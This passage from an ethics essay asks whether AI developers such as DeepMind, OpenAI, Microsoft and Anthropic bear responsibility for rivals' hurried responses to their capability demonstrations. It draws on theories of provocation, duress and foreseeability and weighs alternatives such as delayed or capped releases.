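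Premise 2 therefore holds for pure informing but not for pressing. A demonstrator who enables a rival has still made only truths known, so the defence has to rely on premise 1, which is weak in that case for the reason Scanlon gave.

Defenders can reply that competitive pressure of this kind is usually innocent. Nobody has a right to keep their customers, so the first shopkeeper does not wrong her competitor by winning some of them. This answers the competitor's complaint, but it is a poor answer to the staff, who never agreed to compete. Similarly, if Google lost searches to ChatGPT, OpenAI did not wrong Google, but third parties who would bear the risks of a hurried product might have a complaint against both companies.

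### AlphaGo

AlphaGo comes close to satisfying premise 2. DeepMind took no customers from the Chinese or South Korean government, and either could have ignored the match without losing anything to DeepMind. Even if AlphaGo had never played Lee Sedol, machine learning would have advanced just as quickly elsewhere, and any country that neglected it would have fallen further behind.

The main difficulty is that the match had an effect that the facts alone did not. DeepMind's January 2016 paper was very close to the imagined letter, yet the South Korean government announced its fund only after the match in March. DeepMind drew ministers' attention by choosing a famous opponent and playing him in his own country. But drawing attention to a truth still informs people, and the ministers had not really taken in the news before. Any pressure on them came from voters and newspapers.

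DeepMind also enabled other developers by publishing its method. Tencent could use it to build a strong Go program, which did no obvious harm. The link to the Chinese officers who discussed AlphaGo is less direct, because they reasoned from a board game to military command. If DeepMind were responsible for that, any scientist would be responsible for every mistaken analogy that someone drew from her results. The demonstrator's defence works well for AlphaGo, though it is stronger for the match than for the paper, which gave other developers a method.

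### ChatGPT

ChatGPT is closer to the Sunday shop. Google already had LaMDA, so its managers would have learned nothing from a letter saying that a fluent chatbot was possible. A letter saying that a million people would sign up within five days and tolerate the chatbot's mistakes might have influenced them somewhat. But OpenAI could hardly have written that letter, since the response surprised its own staff, and it could find out how people would respond only by releasing the product.

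ChatGPT therefore affected Google partly by informing it about demand and the public's tolerance. Much of the remaining effect came from pressing Google, since ChatGPT threatened the company's search business and its standing with investors and its own researchers. Premise 2 fails for that part, because OpenAI helped bring about people's use of chatbots to answer their questions, as well as informing Google of it.

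Baidu's case differs because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, so Baidu lost few searches to it. Baidu mostly learned from ChatGPT what was possible, though any engineer who could study the chatbot's answers also got some help in building a rival. The defence can therefore apply to one rival's conduct after a launch but not to another's.

Because premise 2 fails, OpenAI loses its blanket defence for putting pressure on its rivals. This does not mean OpenAI did wrong, since companies put pressure on one another every day and customers often benefit. A critic still has to show that this release posed a risk to others and that OpenAI did not have a good enough reason to take it.

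### When pressing becomes provocation

Ferzan's account of provocation suggests when showing a result could make someone responsible for what a rival builds, although she was writing about violence. On her account, a person is a provocateur only if he knows that his conduct may lead someone to attack him and goes ahead without justification. A man who sleeps with a woman without knowing that she is married may enrage her husband, but he is not a provocateur, because he did not know of the risk.

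Ferzan describes two ways to provoke someone, which are giving them a reason to act and clouding their thinking. Shakespeare's Iago does both when he falsely tells Othello that his wife is unfaithful and makes him jealous. A demonstration can also have both effects. News of a working system gives a rival a reason to invest, and a public humiliation may make its leaders too alarmed to weigh that reason properly, as some Americans were after Sputnik. A demonstrator that designed its launch to frighten a competitor would be closer to Ferzan's provocateur than one that published the same result in a journal.

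Provocation does not excuse the person who responds. Ferzan borrows a judge's example of a white supremacist who shouts racist abuse at a funeral and then shoots the mourners who rush at him. The mourners do wrong by attacking, but he still loses his right to shoot them in self-defence. In her view, he cannot complain of a danger he knowingly and unjustifiably created.

Applied to AI, this would mean that a developer that had knowingly and needlessly provoked a race could not use the rival's speed to justify cutting its own precautions. Other theorists would reach a similar result differently. According to *Exculpation as Inculpation* (Christopher, 2017), most of them would let the provocateur defend himself but punish him for contriving the need to do so. On that approach, the developer could defend its position in the race but would have to answer for starting it.

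The comparison with self-defence is imperfect because the funeral provocateur mainly endangers himself and his attackers, while an AI race could endanger people who have no part in it. Ferzan's treatment of Iago fits that danger to outsiders better. Iago put Othello's wife in danger, so he has a duty to save her if he can, even though Othello would be the killer.

The best objection to applying these ideas to product launches is that they could let some people's bad behaviour restrict what everyone else may do. Ferzan raises this problem herself. If a bully threatens to shoot a woman for leaving her house, she is still entitled to go out, even though she knows he might shoot her. Ferzan wants a theory that also protects the freedom to tell the truth. A company could likewise argue that it is entitled to launch a lawful product even if a competitor is likely to respond recklessly.

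Ferzan reports a dispute between two legal philosophers that bears on this reply. Antony Duff argues that a person who merely knows what others will do can sometimes treat it as none of her business. For example, a doctor who prescribes contraceptives to a teenager needs to consider only her patient's health, even if the prescription makes it easier to break the law on under-age sex. Michael Moore answers that a person who is free to take risks herself is not thereby free to expose others to them. He denies, for example, that anyone has a moral privilege to send a jogger across Central Park at night to fetch cigarettes.

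Both have a point, and which is right probably depends on the size of the danger. OpenAI could reasonably treat the quality of Bard's scuba diving advice as Google's responsibility, but it would be harder to say the same about a race that OpenAI believed might end in a catastrophe.

### The rival's plea that it had no choice

A rival may also defend what it builds. On 13 September 2026 Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who writes the low-level programs that make AI chips run efficiently, published a blog post about his work. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates parts of it. Liu expected AI to match him at his speciality within six months to a year. He wrote that he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too", because if he slowed down or sabotaged DeepSeek's training, other companies would develop their models anyway and end his career in the same way.

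The first argument is that Liu's refusal would make no difference, because others would build the systems regardless. That does not show that he acts unfreely. A looter still chooses to take a television even if the next looter would have taken it. The second argument is that he would lose something by refusing. This is weaker than it looks, because he expects to lose his career as a specialist whatever he does.

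Liu also said he chose his employer because he thinks the most advanced AI should be open and cheap for everyone, and he does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. He compared Anthropic's control of the strongest AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies, a comparison that Zhang calls abhorrent. Whether or not his reasons are good, offering them implies that he had a choice. Liu was writing for himself, and DeepSeek has not endorsed his post, so it is poor evidence of the company's motives.

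Companies make the same plea when they say that competition leaves them no alternative. The usual reply is that competitive loss is not duress. Courts generally accept a duress defense only from someone who faced a threat of death or serious injury and had no reasonable way out. OpenAI demanded nothing of Google. Google stood to lose customers it had no right to, and it was rich enough to test Bard for longer. Ferzan, discussing entrapment, distinguishes causing an action from compelling it.

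The reply is less convincing when the rival is a government that fears for its country's safety. Stalin expanded the Soviet bomb programme for security rather than commercial reasons. Chinese officials reportedly feared that the United States could turn Mythos into a weapon, and a state that leaves itself open to attack may lose far more than money. Duress is still the wrong excuse, because a government can choose among several responses, including better defences and negotiation. It would do better to argue that building its own system was the least bad option, a claim that others could then examine.

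The rival's plea that it had no choice is also a problem for the demonstrator, because Premise 1 covers only what free people do. If the plea were true, the demonstrator could no longer cite the rival's freedom to deny responsibility. Williams stated the autonomy doctrine with an exception for a second person acting under "pressure or stress resulting from the defendant's conduct". The exception should apply only when the pressure leaves no reasonable alternative. A broader reading would cover Google in the winter of 2022, but it would also make any company that cut its prices answerable for whatever its competitors did to keep up. Google had alternatives, so its managers acted freely enough to be fully responsible for their decisions.

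### Why responsibility is not a fixed sum

Even if Google's managers were fully responsible, OpenAI could be responsible too, because one party's responsibility need not reduce another's. Damages are different because the court is dividing a loss of a definite size. If it awards an injured person $100,000 and finds one defendant 70 per cent at fault, it may order the other to pay only $30,000.

Blaming one person for a harm does not require blaming another person less. A person who plans a murder and the person who carries it out can both go to prison for it, and neither sentence has to be shorter because of the other. In Blomberg's example, the killer's guilt does not reduce the guilt of the man who told him the truth in order to bring about the killing. How much blame each deserves depends on his own aims and on what he foresaw. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman similarly argued in "Intervening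 Agents and Moral Responsibility" (1985) that a second agent's intervention does not by itself lessen the first agent's responsibility.

The person who acts last often seems worse than the one who set him off. This is usually because the first person tends to know less about the outcome, have less control over it and want it less, rather than because blame is divided between them like a pie. When Blomberg removes these differences, the first person no longer seems less guilty. Most real demonstrations do have these differences, so the demonstrator will often deserve less blame than the rival, and may deserve none.

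By the same reasoning, a rival cannot pass its responsibility back. When Google accepted a lower score for fairness in its new products, it became responsible for the lower standard, and nothing OpenAI did could reduce that. If ten more companies had lowered their standards that winter, Google's responsibility for its own decision would have been the same. OpenAI's responsibility for pressing Google, whatever that amounts to, would not have changed either, because it depends on what OpenAI knew and wanted when it released ChatGPT.

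## What the demonstrators foresaw, wanted and could have done instead

Much of what OpenAI's leaders knew and wanted in 2022 is now public because of a lawsuit. Elon Musk, who helped found and fund OpenAI, sued the company in February 2024, and early in 2026 a California court unsealed thousands of pages of messages and testimony. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) contains extracts.

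A demonstrator is more to blame for a rival's response if it could foresee that kind of response, and even more if it wanted one. It is less to blame if nothing less provocative would have served its purpose. An ambulance driver and a man late for lunch may both know that speeding could kill someone, and neither wants that, but only the ambulance driver has a purpose that requires speed.

### What DeepMind could expect

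In March 2016 DeepMind had little reason to expect governments to respond to a Go match. The nearest precedent was the 1997 chess match in which IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It made headlines worldwide, but governments did not rush to adopt AI plans.

DeepMind could more easily foresee that a company would respond, because Google's lead in AI had already provoked some people into starting one. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of released documents, includes a May 2015 email in which Sam Altman told Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". They and others launched OpenAI that December, about seven weeks before DeepMind announced AlphaGo's first victory, so DeepMind could not have prevented its founding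 by staying quiet about Go.

DeepMind had better reason to expect governments to respond when it took AlphaGo to Wuzhen in May 2017 than it had before the Seoul match, because South Korea's president had publicly credited the Seoul match when she announced a trillion-won fund. But China's plan was nearly finished by then, so the Wuzhen match probably had less effect on policy. Someone who takes an unjustified risk is to blame even if nothing comes of it, so a critic of DeepMind would have a stronger case against the Wuzhen match than the Seoul one. That case would still be weak, because a national AI plan is not a harm in itself, and DeepMind would also have had to foresee that someone would use the plan to do harm.

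DeepMind had a quieter way to test AlphaGo. Around New Year 2017, the program played 60 fast online games against leading professionals under the name Master and won them all. DeepMind did not reveal that Master was AlphaGo until the end. The games tested the program against the best human players without a public match or the humiliation of a named champion. But DeepMind also wanted the public to see what AI could do, and anonymous games could not show that until the company explained them.

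### The launch of a "research preview"

Long before ChatGPT, OpenAI wrote in its Charter that it was concerned about the last stage of AGI development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that if a careful project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it instead. The Next Web (2018) reported the Charter that April as part of OpenAI's effort to avoid an arms race. OpenAI also wrote that it had to be "on the cutting edge" to have any influence, a goal that made other laboratories likely to feel they had to keep up.

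OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a "low-key research preview". Willison (2023), a programmer whose blog collects reporting on AI, quotes an account of a staff betting pool on how many people would use the chatbot in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but a million people signed up within five days. Many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not notice the launch.

According to other accounts, too, OpenAI expected little of ChatGPT. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told Forbes that "None of us were that enamored by it." Forbes reported that managers had shelved the chatbot that autumn to work on tools for particular fields. They revived it in November, after those tools failed to catch on inside the company and as programs such as the image generator Stable Diffusion set off a boom in AI products. John Schulman, who helped build ChatGPT, expected it to gain a following,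 but not such a large one.

Their low expectations were reasonable. OpenAI had sold access to its language models since 2020 without alarming Google, and the public had ignored Meta's Blenderbot that summer.

English law can hold people liable for a harm that was worse than they could have foreseen, but generally not for a kind of harm they could not have foreseen. In a case from the early 1960s, molten metal burned a worker's lip and the burn set off a cancer that killed him. His employer could have foreseen a burn but not a cancer, and the court still held it liable for his death. In another case from those years, oil leaked from a ship in Sydney Harbour and caught fire, damaging a wharf. The judges accepted that the ship's operators could have foreseen the oil fouling the wharf but not burning on water, and did not hold them liable for the fire.

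OpenAI's surprise resembles the employer's. It misjudged how many people would use ChatGPT, but its 2018 Charter had already warned of a race that leaves too little time for safety. Its best reply is that the Charter was about late-stage AGI development, and a chatbot with obvious flaws was nowhere near that stage. The distinction is fair, but competitors who lower their safety standards early may not raise them later.

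Surprise at the scale matters more in ethics than in a claim for damages, because people decide whether to take a risk based on how large it seems. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there was a 5 per cent chance of rivals rushing out competing products if ChatGPT drew 100,000 users in its first week, and a 60 per cent chance if it drew a million. If OpenAI's managers gave the larger figure one chance in ten and otherwise expected the smaller one, the overall chance of a rush, on their estimates, was 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 60, or 10.5 per cent. Taking a risk of about one in ten is easier to defend than taking one of six in ten, but the managers would still have had to ask whether the launch was worth it.

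OpenAI's board had no chance to ask that question. Helen Toner, a director at the time, said in 2024 that the company announced ChatGPT without telling the board beforehand (Fortune, 2024). Tasha McCauley, another former director, said in her deposition that this was one reason the board dismissed Altman in November 2023. Both had an interest in justifying the dismissal. Managers also considered the launch minor, which could explain why they didn't tell the board. But under the Charter, OpenAI's main duty was to humanity, and the board was responsible for holding managers to that duty.

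### Expecting rivals to give up

In the months before the launch, OpenAI's leaders hoped that its releases would discourage rivals. On 1 October 2022, Altman told the board that he wanted to beat Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, to releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own hardware. In the email, which Willison (2026) reproduces, he wrote that this "helps discourage others from releasing similarly-powerful models" and would make it harder for new projects to raise money.

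The email was about a different product, so it does not explain why OpenAI launched ChatGPT. It shows that two months before the launch, the chief executive believed that releasing a model first could scare off competitors. In terms of the earlier investment example, he assumed that coming second would be worth little. That may be true for a start-up looking for investors, but Google had money, a model of its own and a search business to protect.

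Other messages from 2022 express the same hope. Heath quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who worried that the company was "not going far enough to really hurt stability". Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, wanted to reach as many developers as possible, partly to keep OpenAI's lead and reduce competition. But she added that rushing out a model because of a rumour about Stability, whatever the consequences, was "not in line at all with my motivations".

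These messages weaken the excuse that nobody could have expected a rival to respond. Altman had considered how rivals respond to releases and predicted that they would hold back. That may have been an honest mistake, but his company's Charter gave him reason to consider the opposite outcome.

### Surprise after 2023

OpenAI studied the problem before releasing GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) defined "acceleration risk" as the danger that racing would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring forward advanced AI. It gave this risk as one reason OpenAI had spent six months on safety research and testing before the launch. OpenAI also recruited expert forecasters to predict how changes to the timing, publicity and sale of GPT-4 would affect the risk. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce it, as would a quieter announcement than GPT-3's.

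OpenAI paid forecasters to estimate the risk that releasing GPT-4 would accelerate AI development, so it cannot say that it hadn't considered the danger. The forecasters thought that waiting another six months would reduce the acceleration, but OpenAI released the model in March 2023 without that delay. The company did not publish how large a reduction they expected, so outsiders can't judge whether waiting would have been worthwhile.

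The company also wrote that it had learned from recent releases that quiet publicity may do little when a new capability is easy to use. It did not name ChatGPT, but ChatGPT fits the description. Altman had announced it in a modest thread and warned readers about its limitations, and people spread the news by sharing screenshots. A developer that wants to avoid alarming rivals therefore has to consider who can use the system as well as how loudly to announce it.

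By May 2025 Altman was joking about the episode. He promised "another low-key research preview" and said OpenAI would choose a better name this time "in case it takes off".

No large developer could now plausibly claim that it never imagined a rival might speed up, though the form of a response could still surprise it. DeepSeek may not have expected R1 to alarm American investors, and Anthropic may not have expected its own government to restrict Mythos. Such surprises could excuse a developer for a particular consequence, but not for ignoring the familiar risk that competitors would hurry.

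### Making Google dance

When Microsoft presented its new Bing on 7 February 2023, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge that Google was the "800-pound gorilla" of search and that he hoped it would "come out and show that they can dance". He added, "And I want people to know that we made them dance" (Bove, 2023, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he hopes Google is ready to compete*).

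The remark is weak evidence that Microsoft caused Google's hurry, because the press had reported Google's code red seven weeks earlier and Google had announced Bard the day before Nadella spoke. But it is good evidence that he wanted Google to respond in public and Microsoft to get the credit.

His reason for wanting this is less obvious. Google had about 93 per cent of the search market and Bing slightly over 3 per cent, so Microsoft could have gained more users if Google had done nothing. He may have enjoyed seeing the market leader in trouble. He may also have had a commercial reason, since answering searches with a chatbot costs more than listing links, and Google, which handled most of the world's searches, would bear most of the extra cost.

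Philosophers distinguish the effects a person intends from those she only foresees. One test is what she would do if the effect did not occur. If Google had ignored the new Bing, a demonstrator who wanted it to react would have had a reason to try something more provocative. A demonstrator who regretted the prospect of a race would have been relieved, and would have had a reason to take steps beforehand to make a response less likely. A demonstrator's precautions are therefore better evidence of regret than its statements.

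Many philosophers doubt that intentions determine whether an act is wrong. In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), T. M. Scanlon argued that they seldom do so directly. If a chatbot released in a hurry gives someone dangerous advice, the harm to that person is no smaller because the company that provoked the hurry regretted it. But Scanlon thought intentions matter more for blame, because to blame someone is to respond to what their act reveals about their attitude to others. On this view, Nadella's intentions might not have affected whether launching the new Bing was permissible, but his enthusiasm for a race still affects how much blame he deserves if the race did harm.

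Nadella wanted Google to respond, but that does not mean he wanted it to respond carelessly. He did not ask Google's reviewers to recommend fewer delays or accept lower fairness scores. At most, he foresaw that a frightened company might skip precautions, and he accepted that risk. He is more open to criticism than a demonstrator who tried to avoid a race, but less so than one who hoped a competitor would release something dangerous.

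His remark also can't establish what OpenAI wanted in November 2022, because he works for another company and was talking about another product. The evidence suggests that OpenAI wanted Google to lose its lead. In February 2023 Altman wrote to Musk that OpenAI had helped make sure that neither Google nor anyone else was on course for "unilateral control over AGI". OpenAI probably didn't want Google to speed up, because that would have worked against this aim. But Altman already knew how Google had reacted to ChatGPT when he joined Nadella in announcing the new Bing.

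Microsoft gained less than Nadella had hoped. He later called his challenge to Google "exuberance", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search* (2023). In October 2023, he testified in the US government's antitrust case against Google. Oreskovic (2023) reports in *Satya Nadella wanted to make Google dance* that Nadella said he could not even brush his teeth without feeling Google's power in search.

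### Holding Claude back

In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, Anthropic explained that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research rather than release it. The company wanted to be careful about demonstrating advanced capabilities, even if it did not publish how it had achieved them. It began to offer Claude more widely in March 2023, once others had released similar systems.

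Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Toner praised this decision in *Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They wrote that Anthropic had held Claude back to avoid "stoking the flames of AI hype". In their view, this showed that the company was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT appeared to have caused.

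Their study is about costly signals, which CSET defines as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a price if it fails to keep its word. A company is more believable when it gives up customers to be careful than when it only promises to be careful, because a careless company could make the same promise but would not want to lose the customers. Imbrie and his co-authors classified the delay as an instalment cost, meaning one that the sender continues to bear over time. Anthropic gave up users, income and publicity every month that Claude stayed private.

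Anthropic's restraint could also reassure few people as a signal in 2022, because hardly anyone outside the industry knew that Claude existed. After the restraint ended, it could show regulators and customers in 2023 what kind of company Anthropic was, but it could do little to calm the competition in 2022.

Altman objected to the study when he met Toner, who was still on OpenAI's board. In an email that The New York Times later saw and Futurism quoted, he complained that they disagreed about how much damage the study had done. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI, and he thought any criticism from a director would carry a lot of weight. His concern was reasonable for a company under investigation, but it was about the effect of her criticism rather than its accuracy. Toner had written as a researcher at Georgetown, though readers would probably still have connected her with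 OpenAI's board.

It is harder to establish that the delay slowed anyone down, partly because word of Claude may have leaked. A writer on an internet forum about AI safety guessed that there was about a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI had developed ChatGPT largely because someone there had seen or heard about an impressive demonstration of Claude. But the messages from the lawsuit mention Stability rather than Claude as the competitor on OpenAI's mind, and the Forbes account gives other reasons for the launch. The guess shows how a private system could provoke a rival, but it is poor evidence that Claude did.

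Another participant in the discussion replied that OpenAI could have felt pressure from Anthropic and that Anthropic had still shown restraint. He ranked five ways to handle a new system, from the one that would speed up AI least to the one that would speed it up most: not building it, building it in complete secrecy, letting competitors find out about it, publicising it with demonstrations, and selling it to the public. On his ranking, Anthropic did much less than OpenAI to speed up AI, even if its secret leaked.

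The benefit of the delay was also limited. If Anthropic could have launched Claude at the start of September 2022 and alarmed Google as much as ChatGPT later did, its restraint postponed Google's code red by at most three months, because OpenAI launched ChatGPT at the end of November. A company that rivals could overtake at any time can expect only a short delay from holding back. Three months may still be worth having if other people use them well.

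Anthropic did not make this restraint a permanent policy. In *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a LessWrong discussion of a later model, a commenter says Anthropic told him that it had no policy against releasing models well beyond the state of the art, and that it believed Claude 3 had been noticeably ahead when it came out. Some people who had spoken to Amodei had a different impression. In February 2026 Anthropic also dropped a commitment to pause development when its safety measures fell behind. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping unilaterally "wouldn't actually help anyone" if competitors carried on.

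Kaplan's argument would also have applied to the 2022 delay, since OpenAI carried on then too. It is strongest against a long pause by one of several equally capable companies, because the others would soon replace it. The first company to reach a capability is in a different position, because it may be a while before anyone else can demonstrate it.

### GPT-2 in stages

OpenAI had tried its own form of restraint in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage of text fairly convincingly. It published a paper, examples and a small version of the model with less than a tenth of the parameters, but withheld the full model because it feared people would use it to write false news, spam and abuse. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had found no strong evidence of misuse.

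OpenAI knew that others could reproduce GPT-2. It said in February that its strategy of withholding the full-sized model would limit how many groups did so at first and give people time to discuss the implications. In August two Brown University graduate students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own version, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Withholding the model had therefore delayed a public copy by about six months, during which OpenAI and its partners studied how well people and software could recognise the model's writing.

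The staged release did less to slow rivals. OpenAI explained in its paper that GPT-2 used a familiar design with more data and more parameters, which was most of what another laboratory needed to know. That August, Nvidia announced that it had trained a language model with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as GPT-2. Many researchers inside OpenAI had also doubted that language models would lead far, but because of GPT-2, some there began to think larger versions might be the fastest route to AGI.

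Withholding the model also attracted attention. Newspapers reported that OpenAI had built a text generator too dangerous to release, which was more newsworthy than a modest improvement in predicting words. Much the same happened with Mythos in 2026.

### Reasons for showing a capability

OpenAI's main argument for releasing its systems is that people need practice with them. Altman argued in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023) that a gradual transition gives people and governments time to understand AI, adapt the economy and make rules. He also thought a developer learns about a system's faults from its users. OpenAI calls this approach iterative deployment and endorsed it again in a 2026 statement of principles. Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* (2026) quotes the company's view that "society needs to contend with each successive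 level of AI capability". It also calls the statement a "180-degree shift" from the Charter's position on competing with other laboratories.

Developers have also offered other reasons, such as warning the public, giving defenders time and avoiding secret progress. A good reason for showing a capability does not justify every way of showing it. The table gives a rough judgement of whether three less provocative alternatives to a public launch would serve each purpose equally well.

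| Purpose | Brief selected people in private | Delay the demonstration | Show the result but not the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the public | No | Only if the danger is not close | Yes |
| Give defenders time | Yes, if they are few and known | Yes, if they have access meanwhile | Partly |
| Let society adapt | No | For a short time | Yes, if people can use the system |
| Avoid secret progress | Partly, if outsiders can inspect | No | Yes |

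A warning has to reach people who are not already paying attention. The Go match reached such people in South Korea after DeepMind's paper had failed to, but it also made ministers want to catch up. A demonstrator can't easily produce one effect without the other, though it can usually withhold the method. Publishing how AlphaGo worked informed Tencent's engineers but taught the public nothing more about the importance of AI.

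Defenders can often work without publicity. Software companies routinely tell one another about flaws in private and publish the details after repairing them. Anthropic followed a version of this practice with Project Glasswing, but announced the project on the day it published a 244-page report on the model, as the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* notes. A few months of private briefings might have given the partners the same head start without telling every rival how strong the model was. Anthropic could answer that a secret shared with more than 50 organisations would soon have leaked, and that other companies also needed a warning to repair their systems faster. It could also say that a detailed report let outsiders examine its claims. These are good reasons to publish something, but a shorter notice would have been enough for the first two.

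Gradual adaptation is the best argument for letting people use a system, since reading about a chatbot doesn't get them used to it. But a release may also make the next system arrive sooner. If people need 12 months to adjust to each generation of AI and developers take 12 months to build the next, people can keep up. If each release alarms rivals enough to cut that interval to 9 months, people fall 3 months further behind with each generation and are a year behind after four. Iterative deployment works only if it shortens the time people need to adjust by more than it shortens the time between systems.

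OpenAI could have gathered the feedback it wanted from ChatGPT with fewer users. Its most optimistic employee expected 100,000 people in the first week, so the company could have closed registration at that number and still received all the feedback it had counted on. It had used waiting lists before, for GPT-3 and for its image generator DALL-E 2. With a cap, Google's managers would have had weaker evidence of demand, and Google would have lost fewer searches. The managers might still have learned that a million people were waiting, and OpenAI would have had to turn away users any company would want. But in November 2022 the cap would have seemed a small sacrifice, because nobody expected to need it. OpenAI's failure to set one is the strongest criticism of the launch, because the criticism depends only on what the company believed at the time.

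OpenAI could also have given a private demonstration, as it had several times before. On 24 August 2022 Altman showed GPT-4 to Bill Gates and Microsoft's leaders at Gates's house, according to a manuscript among the court documents. Toner testified that the company had demonstrated it to the board that summer. Such meetings could inform a partner and a few directors, but they could not have prepared schools or newspapers for a chatbot that wrote fluent essays. A wider series of briefings might have given governments some warning.

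The argument against secret progress is partly about power. If a company develops very capable AI without telling anyone, nobody else can object, and it may control the technology before others know it exists. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom concluded that greater openness would probably be good for society in the short term, because people could use new work sooner. He thought the longer-term effects depended on what developers were open about. Openness about safety measures and goals was probably beneficial, but openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities could make the race between developers tighter just before advanced AI arrived. The winner might then be a developer that had skipped every precaution that took time.

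Bostrom's analysis therefore supports only part of the usual defence. A developer could tell the public what it is trying to build and how it tests for danger while saying less about how well its latest system performs. But people may need to know what the system can do to judge whether the safety measures are good enough. Independent inspectors could examine the system and report whether it met agreed limits. That would address secrecy with less publicity than a launch, provided the inspectors were free to report any danger they found. In 2022 no government had set up such an inspection scheme for chatbots, and OpenAI could not have created one alone in a few weeks.

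CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* notes that governments and companies have to choose whether to reveal a capability, how to reveal it and through which channels. The choice depends on whether rivals trust whoever reveals the capability. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for developers to "pace the frontier", and Altman and Musk supported him. China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, called this "a coordinated play" by American companies. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports that the newspaper thought the companies aimed to blunt China's progress, win favourable policies at home and keep investors enthusiastic.

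China Daily has its own reasons to say so, and the same article called for Chinese-American cooperation on dangers that neither country could manage alone. But its suspicion is understandable, because a slowdown that everyone observed would help whoever was ahead stay ahead, and Anthropic had said in April that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead. Amodei's call would be more convincing to a Chinese reader if Anthropic gave up something that mattered to it, as it did when it kept Claude private in 2022. Even then, a Chinese laboratory might conclude that the Americans had paused only because their lead allowed it, and use the time to catch up.
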